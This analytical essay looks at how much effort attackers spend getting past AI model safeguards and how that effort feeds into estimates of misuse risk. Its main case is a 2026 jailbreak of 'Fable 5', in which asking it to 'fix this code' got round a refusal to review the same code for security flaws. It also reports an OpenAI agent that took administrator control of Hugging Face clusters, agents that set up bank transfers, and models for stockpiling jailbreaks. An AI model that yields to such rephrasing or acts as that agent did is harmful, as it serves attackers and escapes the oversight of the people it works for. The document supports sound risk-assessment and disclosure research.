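News Times (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He cited a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. A foreign intelligence service already employs skilled hackers, so it would care much less about how much effort a jailbreak takes than about whether the output is better than what its staff could get with other tools.

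David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's side the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that he wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's full hacking abilities. By his account, officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks considered any bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon serious. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue (*They screwed us*, 2026).

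The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. The White House told Axios that officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Mythos had reached a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. If officials mainly feared that the model would spread abroad, how much effort the jailbreak took would have mattered less to them.

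### What Amazon's researchers did

The best public description of Amazon's paper comes from Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, who read it at Anthropic's request. She appears to have been the only outside expert to see it at the time. In an interview quoted by Willison (2026), she said that Anthropic isn't paying her. She also campaigned against the controls.

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the fixes.

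Getting past the refusal therefore took three words and no special skill with AI models. The remaining work is harder to judge, because Moussouris doesn't say how many hours the manual steps took, who did them or how often they failed. The researchers also knew where the planted flaws were. An attacker with unfamiliar code would have to work out which of the model's changes fixed security flaws and which only tidied the program.

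The blogger thezvi argues in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that a user who has to trace the weakness and build the exploit gains nothing meaningful compared with using a weaker model. That holds for most of the results Moussouris describes, but according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in one case the model itself wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports their view that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Most of them can't have based this view on Amazon's results, since Moussouris wrote that her colleagues hadn't read the paper. Their letter is evidence about what other models could generally do in June 2026, not about this jailbreak.

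### Weaker models and a new classifier

Anthropic said on 12 June that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It later published a fuller comparison, in which three less capable models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7) could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

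The company had a strong interest in that conclusion. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, it had filed to list its shares, and Herrera and Nolan describe the controls as an existential threat to the company. In its account, the company also doesn't report how many attempts each model needed or whether the testers showed the models where to look, which made a large difference in the dispute over AISLE's small models. Still, other people can use most of the models it named, so a false claim would have been easy to expose.

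A more basic limit of the comparison is that Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, some of which were simple by Anthropic's account. Even if weaker models can find those, that doesn't show whether "fix this code" would also have led Fable 5 to flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Neither Moussouris nor Anthropic describes a test of that, so the evidence better supports Anthropic's claim that Amazon had shown little extra danger than a claim that there was none.

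Under the Common Criteria, the technique might score 3 points if it requires a proficient attacker or 6 if it requires an expert, and 0 on every other factor. Either score would make it a Basic attack, but using GPT-5.5 for the same job would score about the same, because attack potential measures the effort an attack takes, not what the attacker gains by choosing one tool over another.

On Anthropic's scale, the company's findings would put capability gain at zero and the jailbreak at CJS-0, the lowest rating. Whether the technique reaches flaws that other models miss is disputed. If it does, the rating could be near the top of the scale, because the technique would probably score high on the other axes too. It is easy to use, works on many programs and soon became public.

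Anthropic then worked with the government on a fix and trained a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, and these extra false alarms partly support her prediction.

The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, not to every way of asking for the same help. Tom's Hardware notes that the filter targets the prompt and that Fable 5 can still identify the vulnerabilities. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic had found able to identify the same flaws. If Anthropic is right about what those models can do, the new classifier hinders attackers very little. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both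 were extraordinarily strong.

Lutnick removed the controls in stages. On 26 June he allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported, while Fable 5 stayed restricted even though it had more safeguards. On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

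### The facts missing on 12 June

Officials may have had information they couldn't publish, but the public accounts leave out most of what anyone would need to judge how much effort the jailbreak took or what it offered beyond existing tools.

| Question | Anthropic's statement of 12 June | Later accounts by Moussouris and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What did the user have to type? | A request to read a codebase and fix its flaws | "Fix this code" |
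| What did the model find? | A few minor, previously known flaws | Known and planted flaws, with one exploit demonstration |
| How many attempts failed? | Not given | Not given |
| How much human work followed? | Not given | Several manual steps, with no hours given |
| Could other models do the same? | Yes, including GPT-5.5 | Yes, according to Anthropic's tests of named models |
| Did it work on flaws that other models miss? | No sign of it in the cases shown to Anthropic | No test described |

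On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for much of this. In their letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they requested the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the decision. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard.

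In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order had rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job. He also said other departments had done no review because the rules didn't require one. The report of the hearing contains no evaluation results. An official had earlier told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. This baseline judgement compares the models' full abilities, not what this jailbreak had unlocked.

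Officials could have answered part of the baseline question by running Amazon's prompts through two or three public models to see whether they found the same flaws, which would probably have taken an afternoon. A test on harder, undisclosed flaws would have taken longer. The government could reasonably argue that it should suspend a possible cyberweapon first and test it afterwards, since it can restore access but can't undo an attack. That argument is strongest for a suspension of a day or two, but Fable 5 was offline for more than two weeks, and defenders lost access to it as well.

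## How missing effort changes an estimate of misuse risk

The officials who suspended Fable 5 had to judge the risk without knowing how much effort the jailbreak took. Knowing this might have changed their estimate a lot or hardly at all, because expected harm also depends on other factors.

### From effort to expected harm

To estimate misuse risk, analysts usually multiply four quantities:

number of would-be attackers × share able and willing to meet the effort × chance of completing the remaining steps × harm per success

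The effort needed to get a model's help determines what share of would-be attackers get it. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people want to cause a certain kind of harm, and anyone who gets the model's help has a 5% chance of completing the remaining steps.

| Cost of getting the model's help | Share able and willing to pay | People who go ahead | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 60% | 600 | 30 |
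| $5,000 | 20% | 200 | 10 |
| $100,000 | 2% | 20 | 1 |

When a report understates the cost of an attack, the error in the expected number of successes depends on how many of the attackers who would pay the reported cost would also pay the true one. If a report puts the cost at $50 when it is really $5,000, the cost is wrong by a factor of 100, but the expected number of successes is wrong by only a factor of three, because a third of the people who would pay $50 would also pay $5,000. A smaller error at a higher cost can distort the estimate more. If the report says $5,000 and the true cost is $100,000, the cost is wrong by a factor of 20 and the expected number of successes by a factor of ten.

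An error in any of the other quantities changes the estimate in proportion. If the chance of completing the remaining steps is 0.5% instead of 5%, there are a tenth as many successes at every price. Estimates of the harm per success can be even further off. *Failure got cheap*, an August 2026 essay on the economics of AI hacking, cites research by Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest showing that the sizes of data breaches are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous breaches account for most of the average. If 99 attacks cost their victims $10,000 each and the hundredth costs $100 million, the average is about $1 million. An analyst whose records miss the hundredth attack would underestimate the risk about a hundredfold.

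The cost of finding an attack matters much less when the attack is shared. Suppose an attack costs $5,000 to find and $50 to copy, and 500 of the 1,000 would-be attackers get a copy before the developer fixes the problem. Those 500 produce 500 × 60% × 5% = 15 successes, and the other 500 produce 5, for a total of 20. If the attack had cost $100,000 to find, the total would be 15.5. The cheaper attack leads to ten times as many successes as the expensive one without sharing, but only about 1.3 times as many with this much sharing. If everyone gets a copy, both totals rise to 30.

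The invented case also assumes that everyone who goes ahead has the same 5% chance of success, which is unlikely. People who can spend $100,000 on an attack probably also have better equipment and more skilled help. Suppose the 20 richest attackers each have a 25% chance of success, the next 180 have a 10% chance, and the remaining 400, who would pay $50 but not $5,000, have a 1.75% chance. The expected number of successes is still 30 if the attack costs $50, but it falls to 23 at $5,000 and 5 at $100,000. Putting the cost at $50 when it is really $5,000 is a hundredfold error, but it now raises the estimate by a factor of only 1.3, because the 400 people wrongly included are unlikely to succeed.

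### When ten hours hardly matter

For some harms, getting past a model's safeguards is so little of the work that leaving it out barely changes the estimate. In an online exchange about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's set of safety commitments, one critic guessed that about ten hours of work is enough to jailbreak practically any model, and argued that this would be a minor inconvenience to anyone serious about building a biological weapon. Davies reports a similar figure, seven hours, for one well-defended model.

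Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, so ten hours of jailbreaking would be 1% of that project. Another participant in the exchange said that a team had taken about 40 hours to develop a general method for getting past the filters on biological questions, which would be 4%. But if the rest of the job takes two hours, ten hours of jailbreaking makes it six times as long.

But an attacker deciding whether to jailbreak a model would compare those ten hours with the time the model saves, not with the length of the whole project. If the model saves 200 hours, jailbreaking takes 5% of that time. If it saves eight hours, the attacker would do better without it. Clymer and colleagues suggest that experts could sometimes rule out a risk solely because jailbreaking clearly takes longer than doing the work without the model.

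Counting hours also leaves out ways a safeguard can stop a project. The ten hours are an estimate for people who are good at jailbreaking, and a beginner working alone might need hundreds of hours or never succeed. Searching for a jailbreak takes many queries, and the developer may notice them. If the search has a 30% chance of leading to an investigation that ends the project, the safeguard prevents 30% of the successes while adding only 1% to the hours. A jailbroken answer may also be wrong, and an attacker who can't tell could lose three weeks in the laboratory, or 120 hours, by following it.

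For biological weapons, the critic is still right that the largest errors are likely to be in estimating how many people can finish the steps after they get instructions. Most beginners in the Active Site trial failed to assemble DNA, even though they had models without safety filters and a stocked laboratory. If an analyst assumes that half of the people with good instructions will finish the remaining steps, when the true share is 5%, the estimate is ten times too high. An error of ten hours in the jailbreaking time would change the estimate very little by comparison.

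### When a small cost decides whether an attack happens

Most criminal hackers want to make money, so a modest cost can decide whether they attack at all. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, give a simple formula for what an attack is worth to them:

value = profit per exploit × number of people affected − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

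Suppose an attacker can make 50 cents from each user of a program that has 1,000 users, or $500 in all. If the attack costs $50, the attacker gains $450. If it costs $5,000, the attacker loses $4,500 and has no reason to try. The same hundredfold error that changed the first estimate threefold here determines whether the attack happens at all. If 10,000 programs of this size exist, the estimate changes from 10,000 attacks to none.

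| Cost of the attack | Users needed to break even at 50 cents each |
|---|---|
| $50 | 100 |
| $5,000 | 10,000 |
| $100,000 | 200,000 |

The formula helps explain why hackers have mostly attacked popular software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but far more than a thousandth as much. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could lower the cost enough to make thousands of small programs worth attacking. They also expect models to tailor attacks to individual victims, for instance by reading stolen emails to find material for blackmail. Tailoring raises the profit per exploit, but it previously took too much human work to do for many victims.

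To test the idea, researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet look for flaws in 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. This cost $270. The model flagged 54 extensions, and the researchers checked each one by hand because the models of early 2025 could not confirm the flaws themselves. They found 19 real flaws, three of them serious.

Finding each serious flaw cost $90 in computing alone. If checking an extension took half an hour at $100 an hour (both invented figures), the checks would have cost $2,700 in total and raised the cost per serious flaw to $990. Carlini and colleagues judged the attack unprofitable even without counting those hours. They pointed out that companies with millions of users pay an average of only $501 for a report of a similar flaw. Models have since become much better at writing exploits, so the checking may now need far less human time, and the conclusion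 that such attacks are unprofitable is out of date.

In another of their experiments, a model moved through a bank's website and set up a $500 transfer at a cost of $3. That cost doesn't include finding a flaw that would let an attacker run code on the bank's site, and the researchers had no such flaw. They copied the model's commands into the browser by hand. The bank's site also asks for a second confirmation before it sends money to a new recipient. The experiment shows that the clicking and typing had become cheap, but not that a theft would cost $3.

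Leaving out human work can also make AI look less useful to criminals than it is. In a test on half a million old company emails, models found about twice as many passwords as a conventional search tool but cost $60 to $100 instead of $1.50. Carlini and colleagues calculate that the model is worth the extra money if a password is worth more than 40 cents, assuming that sorting out false alarms costs nothing. About 30% of the conventional tool's results were false alarms, compared with less than 5% of the model's. Counting the sorting time would probably make the model worth using even if passwords sold for less.

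They also argue that a model's mistakes matter little in this kind of crime, because if 10% of attempts fail when the model reports a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. This holds when a failed attempt takes almost no effort or money, but less so when a person has to check each result. In the browser test, about two-thirds of the flagged extensions had no real flaw.

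*Failure got cheap* argues that when attackers lose little by failing, the important question is how many attempts they can make. Its example is the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The agent took about 17,600 actions, most of which achieved nothing, but it gained administrator control of several of the company's computing clusters, so the attack got much further than The Decoder's account suggests. The attempts weren't independent, because agents left each other messages with passwords and techniques, so the usual formula for repeated attempts can underestimate such an attacker's chance of success. The formula can also overestimate it, because more attempts don't help with a step the model can't do.

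Estimating risk requires knowing the victims' loss, which can differ greatly from the attacker's gain that the value formula measures. Nobody made money from the Hugging Face attack, but *Failure got cheap* cites outside estimates that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing to investigate it.

### Weaker models, saved jailbreaks and falling prices

A single cost figure applies to one model on one date. Attackers can choose another model or wait, and either choice can make the figure a poor guide to risk.

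An attacker needs only the easiest model that is good enough for the job. FAR.AI's prices for a universal jailbreak ranged from $58 to more than $14,200, so the choice of model can matter more than an error in any one model's price. Suppose that, for the 1,000 would-be attackers, a leading hosted model costs $100,000 to jailbreak and gives a 5% chance of success, while an open-weight model costs $50 to use and gives a 2% chance. The 20 people who can afford the hosted model produce one expected success, and the 580 others who would pay $50 produce 11.6. The total is 12.6, but an analyst who looked only at the hosted model would have predicted one.

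The hosted model's safeguards are still useful in this example, because 30 successes would be likely if misusing that model cost only $50. But the safeguards prevent about 17 successes instead of 29, and they would prevent none if the open-weight model improved enough to also give a 5% chance of success.

Open-weight models are closer to that point on some tasks than on others. *Failure got cheap* reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model announced in August 2026, scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on a test of finding software flaws (84.5 to 83.8). On a test of exploiting flaws, it scored 54, while the leading American models scored in the mid-seventies. An attacker who only needs to find flaws would therefore lose little by switching to GLM-5.3, but one who needs finished exploits would lose more.

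The essay also describes a case where defenders switched models. When Hugging Face's investigators asked Claude models to help analyse the attack, the safeguards blocked them, so they installed the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and did the work with that. A criminal blocked by safeguards could also switch to an open-weight model.

Instead of switching models, an attacker with a good jailbreak might save it for a more capable one. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* gives a simple model of this choice. It assumes that the chance that a jailbreak still works halves every h months, and that the benefit of using it grows by the same amount each time model capabilities double, which takes τ months. If using the jailbreak today is worth 1, the expected value of using it after Δ months is

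2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The first factor falls as the attacker waits, and the second rises. Their product is highest at a wait of h/ln 2 − τ months, or about 1.44h − τ. If that number is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once. The essay uses 4.3 months as an example doubling time, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI models can complete.

| Half-life of the jailbreak (h) | Best wait, if τ = 4.3 months | Expected value compared with using it today |
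|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Almost none | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 3.4 times |

If attackers save their best jailbreaks for later, defenders don't see them today, and current safeguards look stronger than they are. The essay's author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, as some do with software exploits, but offers no direct evidence, which would be hard to get because a saved jailbreak leaves few traces.

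The model probably overestimates how long most attackers would wait. In the model, an attacker can use a jailbreak only once, though a careful attacker could use it quietly now and reuse it later. Money next year is also worth as much in the model as money today, while a criminal may need to pay people this month. Both objections are weaker for a government agency with a long planning horizon.

An attacker who waits also pays less for computing. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The full report, Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*, bases this on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and gives the fall as about 47% every three months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold fall a year and cites earlier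 estimates for particular benchmarks and performance levels that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold. These figures all come from ordinary test questions, and nobody has shown that the cost of attacks falls at the same rate. Safeguards also improve, so a future attack may need more attempts, each at a lower price.

Even if computing gets 13 times cheaper each year, the cost of an attack falls that fast only if it consists entirely of computing. The table shows two attacks that each cost $5,000 today, assuming the amount of human work stays the same.

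| Cost today | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 computing, $1,000 labour | $1,308 | $1,024 |
| $1,000 computing, $4,000 labour | $4,077 | $4,006 |

A reader who knows only the $5,000 total can't tell which attack many more people will soon be able to afford. Models may also take over some of the labour, which would make the second attack cheaper too, but falling computing prices don't show whether that will happen.

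### How published assessments treat effort

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the assessment of misuse into three stages. At the plausibility stage, testers check whether a system can do a harmful task at all, and a single success is enough. At the performance stage, they measure how well, reliably, cheaply and easily it does the task and whether it beats other tools. At the observed-use stage, investigators look for people using it for that task.

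Attacker effort matters mainly at the performance stage, so a claim based only on plausibility can't provide the share of attackers in the risk equation. For example, Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 exercise in which students got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and explain how to make them. The exercise drew attention from policymakers and the press, although it had not compared the chatbot with a search engine. Later studies that made this comparison had less clear results. Goldstein and Sastry also warn that too little elicitation can lead to the opposite mistake of underestimating the risk.

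The framework helps an analyst identify the kind of evidence behind a claim, but it has no formula for converting that evidence into an amount of risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes effort qualitatively, by listing barriers for novices.

Clymer and colleagues come closest to putting attacker effort directly into a risk equation. They measure effort as time. Their red team records how long it takes to get past the safeguards for a growing number of harmful requests. The analyst then adds this to the time a novice would need with an unprotected model, and estimates how many novices would work that long.

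In a simplified, invented example, a novice using an unprotected model makes two requests a day and has a 5% chance of success after 60 days and 120 requests. According to the red team, getting past the safeguards for all 120 requests adds 30 days in total, so a novice facing the safeguards needs 90 days to reach the same 5%. If 200 novices would work for 60 days but only 80 would work for 90, the safeguards reduce expected successes from 10 to 4. If someone then publishes a jailbreak that cuts the extra time to one day, expected successes return to nearly 10.

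To find how much risk the model adds, Clymer and colleagues subtract the harm that novices would cause without any AI assistant. If these novices would have had 3 successes without AI, the protected model adds 1 of its 4 successes and the unprotected model adds 7 of its 10. An analyst who forgets this subtraction would attribute all 4 or all 10 to AI.

This method counts several kinds of attacker effort that other methods leave out. It converts account bans into extra days for the attacker, and the red team may look for jailbreaks online or buy them on black markets, as an attacker could. It also lets the developer simulate the sudden release of a universal jailbreak. In one simulation, risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level because novices still needed time to finish their projects. A developer who responds within a month would therefore act in time, but the three months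 come from example settings, not data about real attackers.

However, the equation measures effort only in time, so a jailbreak that needed $20,000 worth of queries but no extra time would count as free. The method also ignores any attempt that takes two weeks or less. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is hard to justify for harms that require only a few requests. The method therefore suits long biological projects, in which jailbreaking is a small part of the work, better than quick, cheap attacks on many targets, in which a small cost can be decisive.

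*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. To find the chance of success, it divides an attack into steps that must all succeed. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, the whole attack has a 35% chance. If AI raises each step's chance to 95%, the attack's chance rises to 60%.

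The estimates are for attackers who already have full access to a model's dangerous abilities, either because they have got past its safeguards or because they use an altered open-weight model. They therefore leave out the effort of jailbreaking. This is reasonable where an open-weight model is good enough, but it overstates the risk where only a well-protected model will do. Other kinds of effort affect the estimates indirectly. For instance, experts may predict more attackers and more attempts if AI makes attacks easier.

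Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one of the scenarios, and they disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. This is partly because a probability can't be higher than 100%, while a guess about the number of attackers has no upper limit. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used language models in place of the experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. Where they could compare the two, the models often predicted a smaller effect from AI on these numbers than people did. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact results.

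| Input | Clymer and colleagues | Murray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers or attempts | Expert guess | Past incidents, adjusted by expert or AI guesses |
| Effort to get past safeguards | Measured by a red team, then extrapolated | Left out |
| Time attackers are willing to spend | Expert guess | No separate input |
| Chance of completing the attack | Expert guess, informed by tests of the model | Past incidents, adjusted by guesses based on test scores |
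| Harm per success | Expert guess | Past incidents, adjusted by guesses |

Even a perfect measurement of effort would leave most of the inputs to Clymer and colleagues' equation uncertain. In the invented case of the 1,000 would-be attackers, a cost of $5,000 leads to 10 successes. With 100 would-be attackers it would lead to one, and with 10,000 it would lead to 100. This hundredfold range is far wider than the threefold change from the error in cost.

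Some decisions don't depend on the number of attackers. Raising the cost from $50 to $5,000 prevents two-thirds of the successes whether there are 100 would-be attackers or 10,000. A developer choosing between two safeguards can compare their effects without knowing how many people want to misuse its model, as long as it has a fair idea of what share would give up at each cost. A government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs the total number of successes, so it has to guess how many attackers there are.

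Murray and colleagues deliberately based their starting estimates on records of incidents from a period when criminals made little use of AI. *Failure got cheap* argues that past rates are no longer a good guide because models have improved so quickly. It concludes that companies should use risk estimates to decide which defences to buy first, not to predict next year's losses.

Counts of actual attacks could show whether the guesses are roughly right, but the results so far are mixed. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, reports that polls in June and September 2026 detected no rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 reported attacks in 2025 in which hackers used or probably used AI, and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. At that rate, the 2026 total would be about 200,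 two and a half times the 2025 total.

Both findings could be correct. A poll of individuals would miss most attacks on companies, and attacks could more than double from a few hundred without affecting enough people to show up in a poll. The database counts published reports, so some of the increase may come from investigators looking harder for signs of AI. The poll is evidence against a sudden large rise in attacks on ordinary people after Fable 5 came out, and an estimate based only on how easy jailbreaking is might have predicted such a rise. The poll is much weaker evidence about rare attacks that do enormous damage, because three months could easily pass without one even if the risk were high.

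## What a study or threat assessment should report about effort

An analyst can put attacker effort into a risk estimate only if the people who ran the attack wrote it down. Nine facts would cover most of what the analyst needs:

- who attacked, and how skilled they were with AI models and in the harmful field
- how many hours they spent, including dead ends
- how many attempts they made, and the rule for combining the results
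- what they spent on computing and anything else
- which tools and what access they got for free
- how they checked the outputs
- what an attacker would still have to do before causing harm
- what the same people could do without the model
- what it costs to use the attack a second time

Most of these take only a line or two to report. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) shows how briefly hours can be reported. Its researchers used a language model to try to identify people in an anonymised set of web searches. They spent 283 hours, including 98 on strategy and planning and 32 on a line of attack that produced nothing, and got 93 hits. Each hit took an average of 3.0 hours in total, 2.0 excluding planning, and 1.6 excluding both planning and the failed line of attack. Because the researchers published this breakdown, readers can choose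 the figure that suits their question.

Reporting the hours spent is just as important when an attack fails, because "no jailbreak found" means little to a reader who doesn't know the time limit. According to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), red teams have worked under limits ranging from 30 minutes to two weeks.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a simple method for assessing the work left to the user, from Scale AI, a data company that sells red teaming. Graders ask what the user would still have to supply. Someone who gets an explanation has to write the code and find a target, while someone who gets working code only has to find a target. Even working code may not be enough on a well-defended network, so a full report would cover all the remaining steps needed to cause harm.

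The comparison without the model takes the most planning. People who have just solved a task with a model can't fairly repeat it without one, because they already know the answer, so testers need either a second task of similar difficulty or a second group with similar skills.

### One invented study, reported twice

Suppose a team tests whether a hosted model will write an exploit for a known flaw in an old program.

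| Item | Short report | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | A novice | An engineer with six years in security found the prompt, and a colleague with no hacking experience ran it |
| Hours | 20 minutes | 160 hours, 90 of them on approaches that failed |
| Attempts | One run, which worked | 220 runs to develop the prompt, with one success, then 20 runs of the finished prompt, with five |
| Money | $3 | $720 in model fees, plus $16,000 for the engineer's time at $100 an hour |
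| Tools and access | Not given | Free agent software, and an account the developer had agreed not to ban |
| Checking | Not given | Automatic test on a private copy of the program |
| Work remaining | Not given | Finding a victim, getting past its defences, avoiding detection |
| Without the model | Not given | A similar engineer took 24 hours, and three novices each failed in 40 hours |
| Second use | Not given | Three other novices who had the prompt all succeeded, in 80 minutes and for $12 on average |

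The full report supports the claim that an engineer needed 160 hours to find a prompt that lets a novice write this exploit in about 80 minutes for $12, and that nobody has tried it on a defended system. A journalist who read only the short report could write "Novice hacks software with AI in 20 minutes for $3".

The short report understates the time it took to find the attack by a factor of 480 and the model fees by a factor of 240. But reporting only the 160 hours would also mislead readers, because they are fixed effort.

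Measuring the same work without the model shows who gains from it. An engineer who wants one exploit would finish sooner without the model, in 24 hours. If the prompt works equally well on other flaws, finding it saves time from the eighth exploit on, when the total is about 171 hours with the model and 192 without. Novices seem to gain far more, but the evidence comes from only six people. If three of the six would have succeeded with or without the prompt, there would still be a 5% chance that all three were in the group that had it.

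### What existing guidance asks for

The main US guidance is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which the standards agency NIST published as AI 800-1. It is a second public draft, and following it is voluntary. For each red-team exercise, it asks developers to record the goal, the team's members and expertise, and the resources, access and time available. It also asks them to compare the team with a realistic attacker. If the team is weaker, they can compensate by giving it more access or dividing the task into easier parts.

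Time available can differ greatly from time used. If a team had two weeks and succeeded in ten minutes, a report that gives only the time available would list two weeks. If the developer made the task easier, the team's hours no longer show how much time an attacker would need, so the report has to describe the help.

In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks for the expected cost per success where testers can measure it. It warns that too small a budget can hide how severe an attack is, while too large a budget can exaggerate the problem.

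The table compares the nine items with the main text of the US draft and with OpenAI's playbook.

| Item | U.S. AI Safety Institute | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Red team's composition and expertise | Not listed |
| Hours | Time available | Elapsed time |
| Attempts | Not listed | Attempts and retries |
| Money | Resources available | Tokens, computing cost, cost per success |
| Tools and access | Level of access | Tools, supporting software, safeguards |
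| Checking | Enough detail to repeat each capability test | Checks for cheating, refusals and faulty tasks |
| Work remaining | Chain of tasks that leads to harm | How closely the test matches the wider claim |
| Without the model | Comparison with tools attackers already have | Not listed |
| Second use | No cost, but developers should consider bypasses that may become public | Not listed |

The UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating safeguards have five steps. Developers state what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the safeguards and evidence are enough. The institute wants third parties to gather or review the evidence. Its summary doesn't specify hours or attempts, but a developer would find it hard to show that safeguards will stop a particular kind of attacker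 without them.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. It covers tests of what a model can do, so a developer would need something else for reporting attacks on safeguards.

### What jailbreak finders may disclose

Outsiders who break a model often can't publish how much effort it took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks that unlock help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher had to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from revealing even fixed jailbreaks without the company's consent, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, findings and communications. A tester who broke a model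 in 30 hours may therefore have to keep that figure secret, leaving the public to rely on whatever the developer releases.

Anthropic's newer programme, for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking, doesn't pay but is much more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. When Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, the only reply was automated.

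Barton-Cooper and Gleave want agreements that keep prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks, alert every affected developer, and publish figures on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long fixes take. Fix times would help analysts estimate how many people could reuse an attack. The proposed statistics don't include how many hours or attempts it took to find a jailbreak, but the clearinghouse could ask for those numbers when it receives a report. Anthropic's draft severity scale would provide only a rough score for ease of use.

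### Objections to detailed reporting

If a developer has promised that its model will never help with weapons, a single successful attack breaks that promise, however much effort it took. Anyone who finds a dangerous jailbreak should therefore report it to the developer at once, before adding up the hours it took.

As Nguyen and colleagues note, a single success doesn't show how much effort an attack takes. Anyone who claims that an attack is easy, cheap or within a novice's reach therefore needs to report how many hours it took. A government deciding whether to withdraw a model needs this information too. AISI has broken every model it has tested, so if one success were reason enough to withdraw a model, the government would have to withdraw them all.

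A more serious objection is that detailed effort reports can guide attackers. In the invented study, naming the failed approaches could save the next attacker 90 hours. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore withholds exact prompts, reusable templates, automation code and detailed settings from the public. Authorised auditors can see the full records under controlled conditions, and developers learn in general terms how their model failed. Similarly, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers share many details of their tests with national AI safety institutes.

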